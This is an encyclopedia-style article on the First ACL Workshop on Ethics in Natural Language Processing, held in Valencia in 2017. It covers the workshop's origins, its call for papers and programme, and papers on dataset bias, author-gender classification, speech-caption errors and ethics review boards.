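# The First Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing (Valencia, 2017)

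## How the workshop came about and what happened on the day

The First ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing (EthNLP) was a one-day meeting in Valencia, Spain, on 4 April 2017. Natural language processing (NLP), also called computational linguistics, is the building and study of computer systems that analyse or produce human language, such as machine translation, spell checkers and automatic captions. The field's main scholarly society is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose European chapter, the EACL, hosted the workshop at its 2017 conference. Conference workshops are small meetings on one subject, with their own organisers, reviewers and usually a published volume. EthNLP's six organisers, Hovy, Spruit and colleagues (2017), published thirteen papers from it in *Proceedings of the First ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, on subjects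 from gender classification to European data protection law.

### The argument of 2016

Two of the organisers had called for a discussion of this kind the year before. Dirk Hovy, an NLP researcher at the University of Copenhagen, and Shannon Spruit, who worked on the ethics and philosophy of technology at Delft, presented a position paper, *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, at the ACL's annual meeting in Berlin in August 2016. The paper began with medicine, where researchers drew up rules for experiments on people after the Nuremberg trials. Research institutions now have ethics review boards that approve or refuse such experiments in advance. Those boards mostly deal with work that involves people directly. NLP researchers rarely had to face one because they mostly used newspaper text and novels, usually already published and often some years old. Hovy and Spruit argued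 that social media changed this because the text now came from living people whom the results could affect. Language also carries a good deal of information about its author, some of it unintended.

The field had published very little on ethics. Hovy and Spruit searched the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive of papers, for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results: a panel discussion, a book review, and one paper that dealt mostly with legal and quality issues with datasets.

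They described four main kinds of harm. One, exclusion, comes from the data. A model treats all language as if it resembled its training sample, so it does worse for people whose language the sample leaves out. They suggested that standard language technology may be easier to use for white men from California than for women or citizens of Latino or Arab descent. They could point to two studies from 2015 that had found significantly lower accuracy for young people and ethnic minorities. One simple remedy is to remove some of the over-represented group's data from the training set.

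Overgeneralization comes from the model, which guesses something about a person when giving no answer would be better. A program that infers personal attributes might congratulate someone on their retirement on their 30th birthday. That mistake is fairly harmless, but the same method, trained on other data, would predict sexual orientation or religious views, and Hovy and Spruit doubted that anyone would accept the same error rate there. They proposed asking, "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" If so, a developer can set a confidence threshold below which the program gives no answer.

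Exposure concerns what researchers choose to study. In one hypothetical example, if researchers kept reporting that one group's language was hard to process, people might come to see the group itself as difficult or abnormal. The opposite fault is too little attention. In a random sample of Twitter data from 2013, 11 of the 31 most frequent languages had no treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical annotation.

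Dual use means that a technique with a good purpose can also serve a harmful one. Analysis of writing style can help scholars trace the origin of a historical text, but it can also identify a political dissident, and methods that detect fake product reviews can also generate them. Hovy and Spruit saw technical remedies for exclusion and overgeneralization, and thought careful research design could help with exposure. They thought a single researcher could do little about dual use and asked for a concerted effort by the community, which is also a fair argument for holding a workshop. They deliberately left out privacy because, they wrote, most of the ethical debate in the data sciences was already about it and nothing about it was specific to language.

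### Earlier meetings and surveys

The workshop was the ACL's first on ethics in NLP, but French researchers had already held two events on the subject. According to Fort (2017), in *Éthique et recherche en Traitement Automatique des Langues*, the French NLP society ATALA held a study day on ethics and NLP on 22 November 2014. Gilles Adda, Maxime Amblard and Karën Fort then organised a workshop called ETeRNAL in Caen on 22 June 2015, alongside the French-language conference TALN. In its call, *Workshop on NLP and Ethics*, Fort (2015) asked how far toolmakers' moral responsibility extends and whether they should be whistle-blowers. The topics included sensitive data, crowdsourcing and bias in evaluation. Lefeuvre, Antoine and Allegre (2015) presented a typology of risk factors for language technologies there, in *Ethique conséquentialiste et traitement automatique des langues*, a year before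 Hovy and Spruit's categories. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2016) introduced a special issue of the journal *TAL* with *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues et de la parole*, in which they asked why their field took less interest in ethics than other sciences did.

An earlier English-language workshop had also addressed ethics in the collection, annotation and application of language data. It took place in Portorož, Slovenia, on 24 May 2016 as part of LREC, a conference on language resources. In the call for the workshop, *ETHI-CA² 2016*, Laurence Devillers and four co-organisers wrote of a "surprising if not shocking white spot" where workshops on ethics should have been, and presented theirs as the first edition of a series. One of the five, Joseph Mariani, had sat on the scientific committee of ETeRNAL, so they almost certainly knew about the French meeting. They emphasised speech, emotion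 recognition and robots, and vulnerable users such as children and the elderly.

The Valencia organisers and Hovy and Spruit's paper brought the subject to a wider audience. In a Cambridge talk, *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology*, Bender (2019), a linguist at the University of Washington and later one of the organisers, credited Hovy and Spruit with raising awareness "within English-language NLP circles", and added that their list was neither exhaustive nor a typology. The French group seems to have welcomed the newcomers. Six weeks after Valencia, Fort listed the workshop among very encouraging international developments, and Fort and Amblard (2018), in *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues*, included it in a timeline that starts in 2010 with a paper on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace where researchers hire people for small annotation tasks.

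The French researchers had also tried to find out how widely their colleagues shared the concern. *Yes, We Care! Results of the Ethics and Natural Language Processing Surveys* (Fort and Couillault, 2016) reports on two online surveys they ran between June and September 2015, the first in French and the second international. Of the 200 people who finished the international survey, 77% wanted the field's conferences to include ethics among the subjects in their calls for papers. Of the 102 who finished the French survey, 59.8% wanted this, about a fifth did not, and another fifth gave no answer. In the international survey, 52.5% considered themselves responsible for the uses of what they built, 23.5% had refused a project on ethical grounds, and only 19% knew of an ethics class in the curricula they took part in.

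Fort and Couillault had 200 respondents, about a fifth of the roughly 1,000 people who register for an ACL conference, and considered this a reasonable proportion of the community. However, the respondents were self-selected, having answered a notice on a mailing list, and Fort and Couillault admit that their questions leaned towards a concern for ethics. The survey shows that some 150 people in the field wanted ethics in the calls, but it is weak evidence that three quarters of the field did.

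### The call for papers

On 22 November 2016, the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies (HITS), a private German research institute that employed one of the organisers, announced in *EACL Workshop "Ethics in NLP"* (2016) that the Valencia workshop would take place on 4 April. The call for papers, ACL's *First Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, still gave the date as either 3 or 4 April. In it, the organisers observed that NLP now played a part in business applications and decisions that affect billions of people every day. They asked whether researchers were unintentionally building unfair biases into their datasets and models, what one may ethically infer from users' data, how the field could prioritise accountability and transparency, and what the larger ethical consequences of the work were.

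The organizers invited papers from NLP, the humanities, the social sciences, public policy and law, on six named topics and any other ethical issue in NLP. Four of the six topics were Hovy and Spruit's categories, most of them somewhat broadened.

| Topic in the call | What the organisers listed under it | Treatment by Hovy and Spruit in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in NLP models | Reporting bias, implicit bias | Demographic bias in data; models and research that confirm existing biases |
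| Exclusion and inclusion | Leaving out groups or beliefs; how and when to involve the people a system will serve | Exclusion of groups, as an effect of the data |
| Overgeneralization | False classifications, for example of a text's author or of names in a text | False inferences about a person, such as age or gender |
| Exposure | Too much or too little representation of languages or groups | The same, with fashions in research topics as a further example |
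| Dual use | Good and bad sides of applications; ties between government, industry and research | The same, with military funding as a further example |
| Privacy protection | Anonymising biomedical documents; protecting users' data in industry; telling the public what companies and governments may know | Left aside as a matter for all the data sciences |

The call listed reporting bias, which Hovy and Spruit had not discussed. People tend to write about what is unusual and leave the obvious unsaid, so a program learning from text gets a skewed picture of the world. The larger change was privacy, which the paper had deliberately left out and the call covered with four examples. Crowdsourcing was not on the list, although ETeRNAL and the LREC workshop had both named it and Fort's group had been criticising the low pay on Mechanical Turk for years. The open-ended last item left room for papers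 on it.

The organisers wanted papers about the actual uses of NLP. They excluded general questions of academic ethics, such as conflicts of interest or double-blind reviewing, unless NLP technology could help to address them. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because how researchers share data or run competitions affects the systems they produce, and the organisers accepted papers on both of these topics.

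Reviewers read the submissions without the authors' names. Long papers could have up to eight pages of content and short papers up to four. Authors could also choose a non-archival submission, presenting a paper without publishing it in the proceedings. The organisers offered this because some journals refuse work that has already appeared elsewhere, an obstacle for the lawyers and social scientists they hoped to attract. All thirteen papers on the programme are in the proceedings, so there is no evidence in the programme that anyone chose this option. The organisers moved the deadline from 16 to 25 January 2017 in ACL's *Second call for Paper*.

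### Organisers and reviewers

The first call lists five organisers: Hovy; Spruit; Margaret Mitchell, an NLP researcher at Google; Michael Strube, a computer scientist who led the NLP group at HITS; and Hanna Wallach, a machine learning specialist at Microsoft Research who also had a post at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The second call lists no organisers, but the proceedings include Bender as a sixth, so she joined at some point between the first call and April 2017.

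Bender was turning to the subject at the same time. She had worked on ethics and NLP since late 2016, beginning with a class for her university's master's programme, according to *Integrating Ethics in the NLP curriculum*, a course outline by Bender, Hovy and Schofield (2020). An adviser to the programme had suggested that it cover ethics. Bender looked for someone to teach the class, found nobody and taught it herself in the winter of 2017, as she recalled in *From Linguist in NLP to Humanist in AI* (Bender, 2019). Her degrees were all in linguistics, so she and Spruit, the only ethicist, came from outside computing, while the other four members of the group came from within it.

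Strube spoke to the press about the workshop. In HITS's *The Dark Side of Natural Language Processing* (2017), a notice from the day of the workshop, he asked that computational linguistics follow the standards of medical research, and added: "Scientists should be aware of how their research could be misused." Hovy and Spruit had made the same comparison with medicine. They had complained that public debate exaggerated the dangers of the technology, whereas Strube told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper, that very few people knew how well computers could analyse unstructured data such as speech or social media posts. The two complaints are compatible, and in the international survey by Fort and Couillault, 91% of respondents thought the public was unaware of both the limits and the possibilities of NLP tools.

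The programme committee, whose members review submissions, had 157 members, a very large number for a workshop with thirteen papers. ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2017), the front matter of the proceedings, lists them without affiliations. Most were NLP researchers, including many of the best known in the field. A minority came from outside NLP, including the law professor Ryan Calo, the philosopher Mark Alfano, the political scientists Molly Roberts and Brandon Stewart, and Solon Barocas and Sorelle Friedler, who worked on fairness in algorithms. Adda, Fort and Cohen, the editors from the French special issue, were also members, which directly links the workshop to the earlier meetings. The organisers did not publish the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

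### The programme of 4 April

Hovy, Mitchell, Spruit and Strube opened the day at 9:30. Invited talks by Graeme Hirst of the University of Toronto and Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath filled the rest of the first session. Hirst studied word meaning and text comprehension, with applications for disabled users. Bryson worked on artificial intelligence, including its transparency, and on political polarisation and income inequality. Quirine Eijkman of Leiden University, who worked on security governance, the sociology of law and human rights, gave the third invited talk just before lunch. Jason Baldridge, co-founder and chief scientist of the company People Pattern, who was interested in how machine learning and human bias interact, opened the afternoon. The programme lists these talks without titles, and the proceedings include no abstracts for them.

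The organisers had chosen four papers for oral presentation, eight for posters and one for a demonstration. Two of the talks dealt with gender. Brian Larson spoke about gender as a variable in research, and Corina Koolen and Andreas van Cranenburgh had studied the attribution of novels to male or female authors. The other two talks, under the heading "Data and Design", were Margot Mieskes's quantitative study of how NLP researchers handle data and a proposal by Jochen Leidner and Vassilis Plachouras for ethics review inside companies and research projects.

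It is uncertain which pair came first, because two versions of the proceedings disagree. ACL's front matter puts the gender session in the morning and data and design in the afternoon. The full volume of the same title, ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2017), has the reverse order. The official record by Hovy and colleagues lists the gender papers first, which fits the front matter, but the order of papers in an archive is weak evidence for the order of sessions on the day.

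The four papers had 15 minutes each, and each pair was followed by 25 minutes of discussion. The organisers brought in discussants from outside the authors' areas of expertise to place the work in a broader perspective. This was unusual in a field where talks normally end with a few questions from fellow specialists. The four invited talks lasted 35 minutes each, more than twice as long as the paper presentations. The remaining nine contributions shared the hour from 16:00 to 17:00 with the afternoon coffee. They included Rachael Tatman's test of YouTube's automatic captions and Rachel Rudinger and colleagues' study of stereotypes in a widely used dataset. A 35-minute panel discussion followed, and the same four organisers closed the day at 18:00.

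Bloomberg, Google and HITS sponsored the workshop, and two of the three also employed organisers. The proceedings do not list the panelists, the discussants or the number of attendees. No attendance figure has been found elsewhere, and registrations for EACL 2017 as a whole would not show how many people went to this workshop.

In their introduction to the proceedings, the organisers identified a theme common to the papers, "the role of tasks, datasets, annotations, training populations, and modelling". These are the stages of building an NLP system: what it is supposed to do, the texts it learns from, the labels people add to them, the people whose language the texts contain, and the algorithm. Described this way, ethics concerns decisions that researchers make in their ordinary work, so an engineer can see where to begin. The list is less useful for questions about who buys a system and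 what they do with it, which had troubled Strube and which the call had covered under dual use. The organisers hoped that the workshop would raise awareness of ethical questions and make them a recurring theme at NLP conferences.

The only trace of a participant's own account is second-hand. Tyler Schnoebelen, who presented a poster on the goals of machine learning projects, summarized the workshop in 2017, and Bender reported his summary on a slide two years later. He concluded that NLP should assist people and not replace them, and that its researchers should engage with disciplines that understand people better. Bender also took her slide's heading from him, a reminder that the L in NLP stands for language and that language means people. Schnoebelen had argued in his own paper for including the goals of the people a system affects, so his summary may reflect his convictions as much as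 the general mood at the workshop.

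## Papers that measured datasets and systems

Four of the thirteen papers reported measurements, each at a different stage of building an NLP system. They covered how researchers handle the data they collect, what paid workers write into a dataset, what a model infers about a text's author, and how well a finished product works for different speakers.

### How researchers handle their data

*A Quantitative Study of Data in the NLP community* (Mieskes, 2017) covers 1,758 papers from five of the field's main conferences in 2016. Mieskes checked them by hand because their descriptions of data varied too much for a program to find. In 704 of them, or 40%, the researchers had collected new data or extended or changed an existing dataset. The share ranged from 26% at Coling to 56% at LREC, the language resources conference.

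About 32.8% of the 704 papers, or roughly 231, used social media or other sensitive data. Only about 3.5% of those, or roughly 8, reported that the data had been anonymised. Mieskes defined sensitive data broadly, as anything users write online themselves and also what others report about them, so not all 231 papers necessarily used confidential information. Some clearly had not anonymised their data, since they printed user names or aliases in their examples. Most of the rest did not mention anonymisation, but Mieskes allows that many of these researchers may have done it without saying so. The actual rate could therefore be well above 3.5%.

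Mieskes notes that 84% of respondents to Fort and Couillault's survey said they considered licensing and distribution when they worked with language data. Licensing is different from anonymisation, but the contrast with published papers suggests that a survey of attitudes is a poor guide to what researchers report.

Mieskes also checked whether other researchers could obtain the data, but the reported figures are inconsistent. In the text, 468 of the 704 papers have a link, which is given as 58% although it is 66%; the table has 65.2%. Dead links are 18% in the text and 15.7% in the table. If the table's figure is a share of all 704 papers rather than of the links, nearly a quarter of the links had failed. Either way, a substantial number had stopped working within about a year of publication, mostly links to personal pages at research institutions. Only about a fifth of the datasets were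 on public hosting services such as GitHub.

Mieskes classified the papers alone, so borderline cases can't be checked against a second opinion. This hardly matters for a gap as wide as 8 in 231, but it would for smaller differences, such as those between conferences. Mieskes proposed that conferences allow authors an extra page to describe how they collected and treated their data, with a checklist for authors and reviewers.

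### Stereotypes in a dataset written by crowd workers

Some datasets contain text that people wrote specifically for them. One is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which researchers use to train and test programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) studied SNLI because it was popular and, with 570,000 sentence pairs, a hundred times larger than earlier collections of its kind. They also suspected that the Stanford researchers' method of collecting the text would encourage stereotypes.

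The Stanford team showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph but not the photograph. The workers then wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption is the premise, and each new caption is a hypothesis labeled entailment, neutral or contradiction, respectively. Workers with so little information have to invent details, and they can easily draw them from stereotypes.

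To find such habits among half a million pairs, Rudinger and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w₁, w₂) = log [ P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) × P(w₂)) ]

Here w₁ is a word in the premise and w₂ a word in the hypothesis. Suppose, with invented figures, that "women" appears in 10% of premises and "gossip" in 0.1% of hypotheses. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01% of pairs, and the PMI would be zero. If they actually appear together in 0.05%, five times the chance rate, the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6.

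In the real data, the five words most strongly associated with "women" included "gossip", "husbands" and "actresses", and the top word for "woman" was "hairdresser". When Rudinger and colleagues looked only at neutral hypotheses, "engineers" and "supervisors" appeared in the list for "men". Gender stereotypes seemed strongest in these hypotheses, perhaps because workers have the most freedom when they write a caption that only might be true.

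PMI is known to overrate rare words, and the top five words for "women" include the misspelling "wemon", while those for "men" include "cds". Rudinger and colleagues dropped pairs that occurred fewer than five times and applied a significance test, corrected for the large number of comparisons. "Hairdresser" and "receptionist" are both in the top five for "woman", but only "hairdresser" passed the test. A reader who looks only at the stereotypical words in such lists can easily see more of a pattern than there is.

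It is also hard to tell where an association comes from. Rudinger and colleagues wanted to separate what the workers had added from any stereotypes already in the captions, but they admit that this can't be done neatly. If the photographs showed more women than men cutting hair, for example, a worker who wrote "hairdresser" was only drawing the obvious conclusion. Individual sentences are better evidence of what workers added. One premise describes an African American man looking at butchered meat on a rack outside a building. The worker, who had to write a false statement, wrote "A black man is in jail", although nothing in the caption suggests a jail. A reviewer of the paper thought that some workers may have seen their task as being outrageously contradictory, which might explain the sentence, though it remains in the data.

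Associations with race, ethnicity and nationality were weaker, partly because workers often wrote false captions by swapping one group for another. As a result, the top words for a group were often the names of other groups. Rudinger and colleagues warn against concluding that other stereotypes are absent, since gender is easier to see in a photograph and the data on smaller groups are sparse.

Researchers have since begun to replace crowd workers with language models, which are cheaper and faster. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the original SNLI instructions to three models released in 2023, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had them write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. They then repeated the PMI analysis. The models' hypotheses contained much the same gender stereotypes as the workers'. Words for men were associated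 with suits, boxing and mowing, and words for women with baking, shopping and dresses. Exceptions included an association between "woman" and "scientist" in Llama's and Mistral's text. The analysis found no clear racial stereotypes, possibly because the models mentioned race much less often than the workers had.

Proebsting and Poliak also tested for a different fault by training a classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, it should be right little more than a third of the time, but it scored 72% on SNLI because workers used telltale words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" in false captions. On the models' text the scores were between 86% and 96%, so the models' writing was evidently even more formulaic than the workers'. GPT-4, for example, used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, typically to contradict a premise. Proebsting and Poliak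 used a single prompt and did not filter the output, which a careful dataset builder would do. They say it is unclear how much such faults harm systems trained on the data.

### Author gender in Dutch novels

Researchers can also introduce stereotypes through their own analysis. For example, studies that compare texts by women and men regularly conclude that women write more about emotions and men use more numbers. *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For* (Koolen and van Cranenburgh, 2017) showed with data how such a conclusion can go wrong, while Brian Larson offered guidelines for using gender as a variable.

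One paper began with 401 novels, originals and translations, that had been bestsellers or library favourites in the Netherlands, nearly half of them by women. A program called LIWC calculated the percentage of words in each novel that belonged to each of 66 categories, such as pronouns, emotions or work. The averages for women and men differed significantly in 48 categories. Pronouns made up 12.6% of the words in women's novels and 10.1% in men's. Women also used more words for emotion and the home, while men used more articles, numbers and words for occupations. Nearly all of these differences fit the stereotypes; the exception was that women used more words for reasoning, such as "cause" and "know".

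The women and men in this collection had not written the same kinds of books. Women wrote almost all of the romantic novels, which made up about a tenth of the collection. Genre is therefore a confounding variable, a factor that differs between two groups and may be the real cause of a difference attributed to something else. If romances contain more emotion words whoever writes them, they raise the women's average even if female and male authors don't differ in general. Koolen and van Cranenburgh checked this by looking only at suspense and general fiction, and the stereotypical differences remained. However, these genres contain narrower ones. The Dutch "literary thriller", for instance, has a characteristic style, and a female author is part of the formula.

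Translation is a further confounder. In general fiction, most of the novels originally written in Dutch were by men, and women's novels were more often translations, so comparing women with men partly meant comparing translated with untranslated Dutch.

To remove both factors, Koolen and van Cranenburgh assembled 50 novels that juries had nominated for two major literary prizes, all literary fiction and all originally in Dutch. Among these, no category differed significantly. Much of the drop from 48 significant categories to 0 follows from the smaller sample. A gap of half a standard deviation would be unmistakable in some 390 novels but would usually go undetected in 50, especially after correcting for testing 66 categories. By a rough calculation, only gaps of about a full standard deviation or more would have been significant.

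Koolen and van Cranenburgh pointed this out themselves and compared the sizes of the differences instead. Among the nominees, the gaps for occupation and anger almost vanished, five others grew, and most of the rest shrank only slightly. This result is much more modest than 48 to 0, but it still supports their argument for some categories. They also plotted the full spread of scores, which showed patterns the averages had hidden. For words about the body, some male nominees scored lower than the women and a similar number scored higher.

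They then trained a classifier to recognise an author's gender from word frequencies. They measured its success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (for women, the share of novels assigned to women that are by women) and recall (the share of women's novels that the classifier finds). F1 is high only if both are high. Averaged over women and men, it was 82.9 out of 100 on the popular novels and 70.6 on the nominees.

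| Novels | Assigned to women | Assigned to men |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, by women (196) | 170 | 26 |
| Popular, by men (191) | 40 | 151 |
| Nominated, by women (24) | 12 | 12 |
| Nominated, by men (26) | 2 | 24 |

For the women among the nominees, precision was 12 out of 14, or 86%, but recall was only 12 out of 24 because the classifier took the other half for men. The F1 was 63.2. On the popular novels, it had mistaken men for women slightly more often than women for men.

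The classifier had learned only from the popular novels, and models generally do worse on unfamiliar material. A general loss of accuracy would have affected both groups, but the classifier identified a larger share of the men than before. Most likely, some of the features it had learned to treat as female came from the genres and translations in the training data. It still got 36 of the 50 right, so some difference seems to remain even when genre and original language are the same. Koolen and van Cranenburgh suggest that the way novelists write dialogue may account for some of it.

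Using prize lists to control for genre may also have introduced a confounder. Only 26% of the authors nominated for the two prizes were women, and if juries favour a style they associate with men, they will have picked women who write that way.

### Errors in YouTube's captions

In *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, Tatman (2017) compared YouTube's automatic captions with what speakers actually said in "accent tag" videos. In this popular type of video, people say where they are from and read a list of words whose pronunciation differs by region, such as "caramel", "pecan" and "aunt". Because everyone reads the same words, genre and translation do not complicate the comparison. The 80 speakers were eight women and eight men from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland.

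The measure was the word error rate, the standard one in speech recognition. It adds up the words that the system got wrong, left out or inserted, and divides the total by the number of words spoken. Tatman presented the results mainly in charts. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, list the averages:

| Region | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
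| California | 38% | 30% |
| New England | 49% | 37% |
| New Zealand | 60% | 27% |
| Georgia | 56% | 37% |
| Scotland | 52% | 55% |
| All five | 51% | 37% |

Scottish speakers had reliably higher error rates than the Americans and New Zealanders. Women had higher rates than men overall, but the gap varied by region, and in Scotland men had slightly higher rates. Tatman names New Zealand and New England as having the widest gaps, although by these averages the gap was wider in Georgia than in New England. Each average comes from eight people, so the ranking is not very reliable.

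The study's error rates are far higher than those for ordinary speech. A Microsoft system of the time had an error rate of 6.3% on recorded telephone conversations. The study used isolated words, so the speech recogniser could not use neighbouring words to guess an unclear one, and the words had been chosen because their pronunciation varies. The study is therefore a good test of whether dialect affects caption accuracy, though it gives little indication of how accurate captions usually are.

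Tatman wondered whether women's higher voices were the cause. She recorded one woman reading the list, made six copies with the pitch raised or lowered by up to 60 hertz, and uploaded all seven versions. Pitch made no significant difference, but there were only 9 errors in 434 words, or 2% (the paper mistakenly gives .002), so a difference would have been hard to detect. YouTube could transcribe the list almost perfectly when someone read it slowly and clearly into a decent microphone, so recording quality and manner of speaking could account for part of the differences among the 80 home-made videos. Tatman's statistical model allowed for variation between individuals, but with one video per speaker it could not fully separate the effect of a person's dialect from that of their microphone.

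She favoured unbalanced training data as the explanation. Google does not disclose the data it used to train its recogniser, but in TIMIT, a standard speech collection, about 69% of the speech is by men.

Later that year Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy*, compared YouTube's captions with Microsoft's Bing Speech for four dialects of American English. Unlike the first paper, this one found no reliable difference in error rates between women and men on either system. YouTube's error rates again differed by dialect and were lowest for speakers of General American. They also differed by race, which Tatman had not been able to examine the first time, and were lower for white speakers than for others. Bing's rates varied by dialect and ethnicity too, but not reliably. The study supports the general claim about dialect, but it did not include speakers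 from Scotland, for whom the first paper had found the clearest dialect effect. Anyone who cites the first paper for a gender gap in YouTube's captions should cite the second one too.

Researchers have continued to find differences in accuracy between dialects. Jimenez and Kern tested YouTube's Spanish captions on seven Latin American dialects and found error rates from 16% for Puerto Rican women to 24% for Argentinian speakers. Variation in recording conditions complicates this comparison too. The Argentinians were recorded in their own region and the Puerto Ricans in New York, San Francisco and London, while the Mexican speech came from a separate collection of TEDx talks.

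*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used more uniform recordings, all from Washington State and of the same word-list task, but had only 16 speakers. Averaged over four commercial systems, the error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. The gaps depended heavily on the system. Amazon's rates ran from 7% to 13%, while IBM's was 21% for both white and African American speakers. The tests date from 2022, so they don't show how today's systems perform.

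### From a disparity to a harm

Such measurements can show that a disparity or pattern exists in particular data, and repeating them can show whether it lasts, but they do not identify who suffers from it or how much. Tatman sorted caption errors by speaker, although the people who depend most on captions are deaf viewers, some of whom, she mentions, call them "autocraptions". If a Scottish vlogger's captions are wrong, the vlogger may never notice, but a deaf viewer in California loses the content. The word error rate also gives every word equal weight, so it cannot distinguish a nuisance from a serious misunderstanding.

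Tatman was more worried about employers, who had begun to use speech analysis in hiring, where an error could keep the speaker from getting a job and might amount to illegal discrimination. She had not tested a hiring system. Evidence about the people affected has to come from other methods. Scott and colleagues cite research in which users felt "othered" when a device failed to recognise their speech. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) argues for including users' experiences and the emotional impact on them when researchers evaluate speech recognition.

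The other studies are further from showing that anyone was harmed. Mieskes did not look for social media users whom someone had identified through a published dataset. Showing harm from SNLI would require training a model on its sentences, finding an application that uses the model, and showing that the application treated somebody worse because of a stereotype. Rudinger and colleagues deliberately stopped before training a model because they wanted a result that did not depend on any particular one.

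## Papers that proposed rules, procedures and tools

The other nine papers recommend ways of working for researchers, companies or both. Two describe proposals that their authors tried on working software, a checklist for programs that write reports and a tool that looks for unfairness in automatic test scoring. The other seven base their recommendations on ethical theory, law, earlier research or professional experience, and their authors had not tested whether the recommendations change what anyone does.

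### Gender as a variable

Koolen and van Cranenburgh showed how comparing women's and men's writing can mislead. In *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, Larson (2017) examined what researchers mean by gender and how they decide which category a person belongs in, which are questions that come before any comparison. The ACL Anthology contained seven papers from 2016 alone that had "gender" in the title and used people's gender as a central variable. Researchers often did not explain where their gender labels came from.

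In the everyday view, there are two genders, which follow from biological sex. Some theorists see gender as something people perform, partly through language, by following social norms and so reinforcing them. Social psychologists have measured it with questionnaires such as the Bem Sex Role Inventory of 1974, which treats independence and athleticism as masculine and loyalty and sympathy as feminine. Larson did not pick one of these views, because the right choice depends on the research question. For instance, a company that wants to sell to independent, athletic people can look for those traits without knowing anyone's gender.

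Larson's ethical argument draws on the Belmont Report of 1979, the standard American statement of principles for research on people. The report calls for respect for people's own decisions, more benefit than harm, and a fair distribution of both. Larson added that sound method is an ethical duty, since readers can't check or repeat a study without knowing how it assigned its labels.

Larson then examined nine published studies, chosen because they were recent or widely cited. In 2002 Moshe Koppel and colleagues predicted the gender of authors in the British National Corpus, using labels whose origin they did not explain. In 2010 Delip Rao and colleagues predicted the gender of Twitter users from their tweets. They had found about 500 users of each gender by starting from sororities, fraternities and hygiene products for women or men, so the researchers' own expectations helped to decide who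 counted as a woman or a man. Five other studies relied on what users had entered in online profiles, but did not mention what options the sites offered or how many users had declined to answer. Larson thought more highly of a 2014 Twitter study by David Bamman and colleagues, including Tyler Schnoebelen. They explained that they had inferred gender from first names using US census data, and they also looked for groups of users whose language did not follow the gender divide.

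Larson proposed four guidelines:

1. State the theory of gender behind the research question.
2. Use gender as a variable only if the question requires it.
3. Explain how the study assigned people or texts to categories.
4. Respect the difficulty that some people have when a researcher asks for their gender.

A reviewer objected that the second guideline might discourage developers from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that the guideline allows the use of gender in such a check because it is necessary there, but that developers who expect to run one should follow the other three guidelines from the start.

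Larson's earlier study of court memoranda by first-year law students illustrates the guidelines. The study tested whether women and men write differently in a genre with firm conventions, so it needed gender as a variable, and the published article defined the term and discussed it at length. The students typed their gender into a blank box and used eight different labels. Larson grouped "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as Gender F, and "Cis Male", "M", "Male" and "Masculine" as Gender M. The artificial names remind readers that the researcher made the groups. The blank box avoided the option "other", which can seem insulting, and a long list of genders, which might have revealed the study's subject. Larson admitted that the result was still two groups, much as in the everyday view of gender, but readers can see how the groups were made and object to them. Larson did not reanalyse any of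 the nine studies, so it is unknown whether better labels would have changed their findings.

### Ethics review inside companies

Jochen Leidner and Vassilis Plachouras worked in research at Thomson Reuters, a company that sells news and business information. In *Ethical by Design* (2017), they proposed that companies set up ethics review boards like those at universities. They argued that data about people affects those people's lives, so an experiment on the data stands in for an experiment on the people.

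"Ethical by Design" extended six of the seven principles of "privacy by design", which the Canadian privacy official Ann Cavoukian had published in 2009, from privacy to ethics in general. Under these principles, an organisation should plan ahead instead of repairing damage, make the ethical option the default, and build ethics into its procedures at every level. It should also cover the whole life of a technology from basic research to delivery, publish its procedures so that outsiders can criticise them, and respect the values of users and of people who take part in experiments. These principles are very general, and a company could endorse all six without changing much. The paper also proposed a review board, which is more concrete.

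The board would examine a project several times. When a product manager or scientist proposes an idea, the board identifies whom it would affect, directly or indirectly, and judges whether the idea is acceptable. The project needs the board's approval before launch, in addition to the usual approval from departments such as finance. The board then examines the detailed specifications, project plan and research methods, and can send documents back with questions. Once the product is in use, the board reviews it at regular intervals.

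Leidner and Plachouras wanted the board to have a veto, preferably used at the planning stage, before the company has spent much money. They accepted that some organisations might choose a weaker arrangement. Members would not need to share an ethical theory and could settle disagreements by voting. Some should be independent of the company, and if its products tend to replace workers, those workers should have representatives on the board. The staff responsible for ethics would report to a vice president for governance rather than to the project's managers, who have an interest in finishing it. Small companies could hire an outside board.

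Leidner and Plachouras also advise employees who find themselves on an unethical project, listing eight responses in rough order of seriousness. The employee can document the facts, voice dissent, raise the matter with senior managers or an ethics board, refuse to do the work, try to persuade the organisation to stop, resign, inform regulators, police or journalists, or demonstrate in public. They do not discuss how the later steps may harm the employee, or what legal protection someone who goes to a journalist has.

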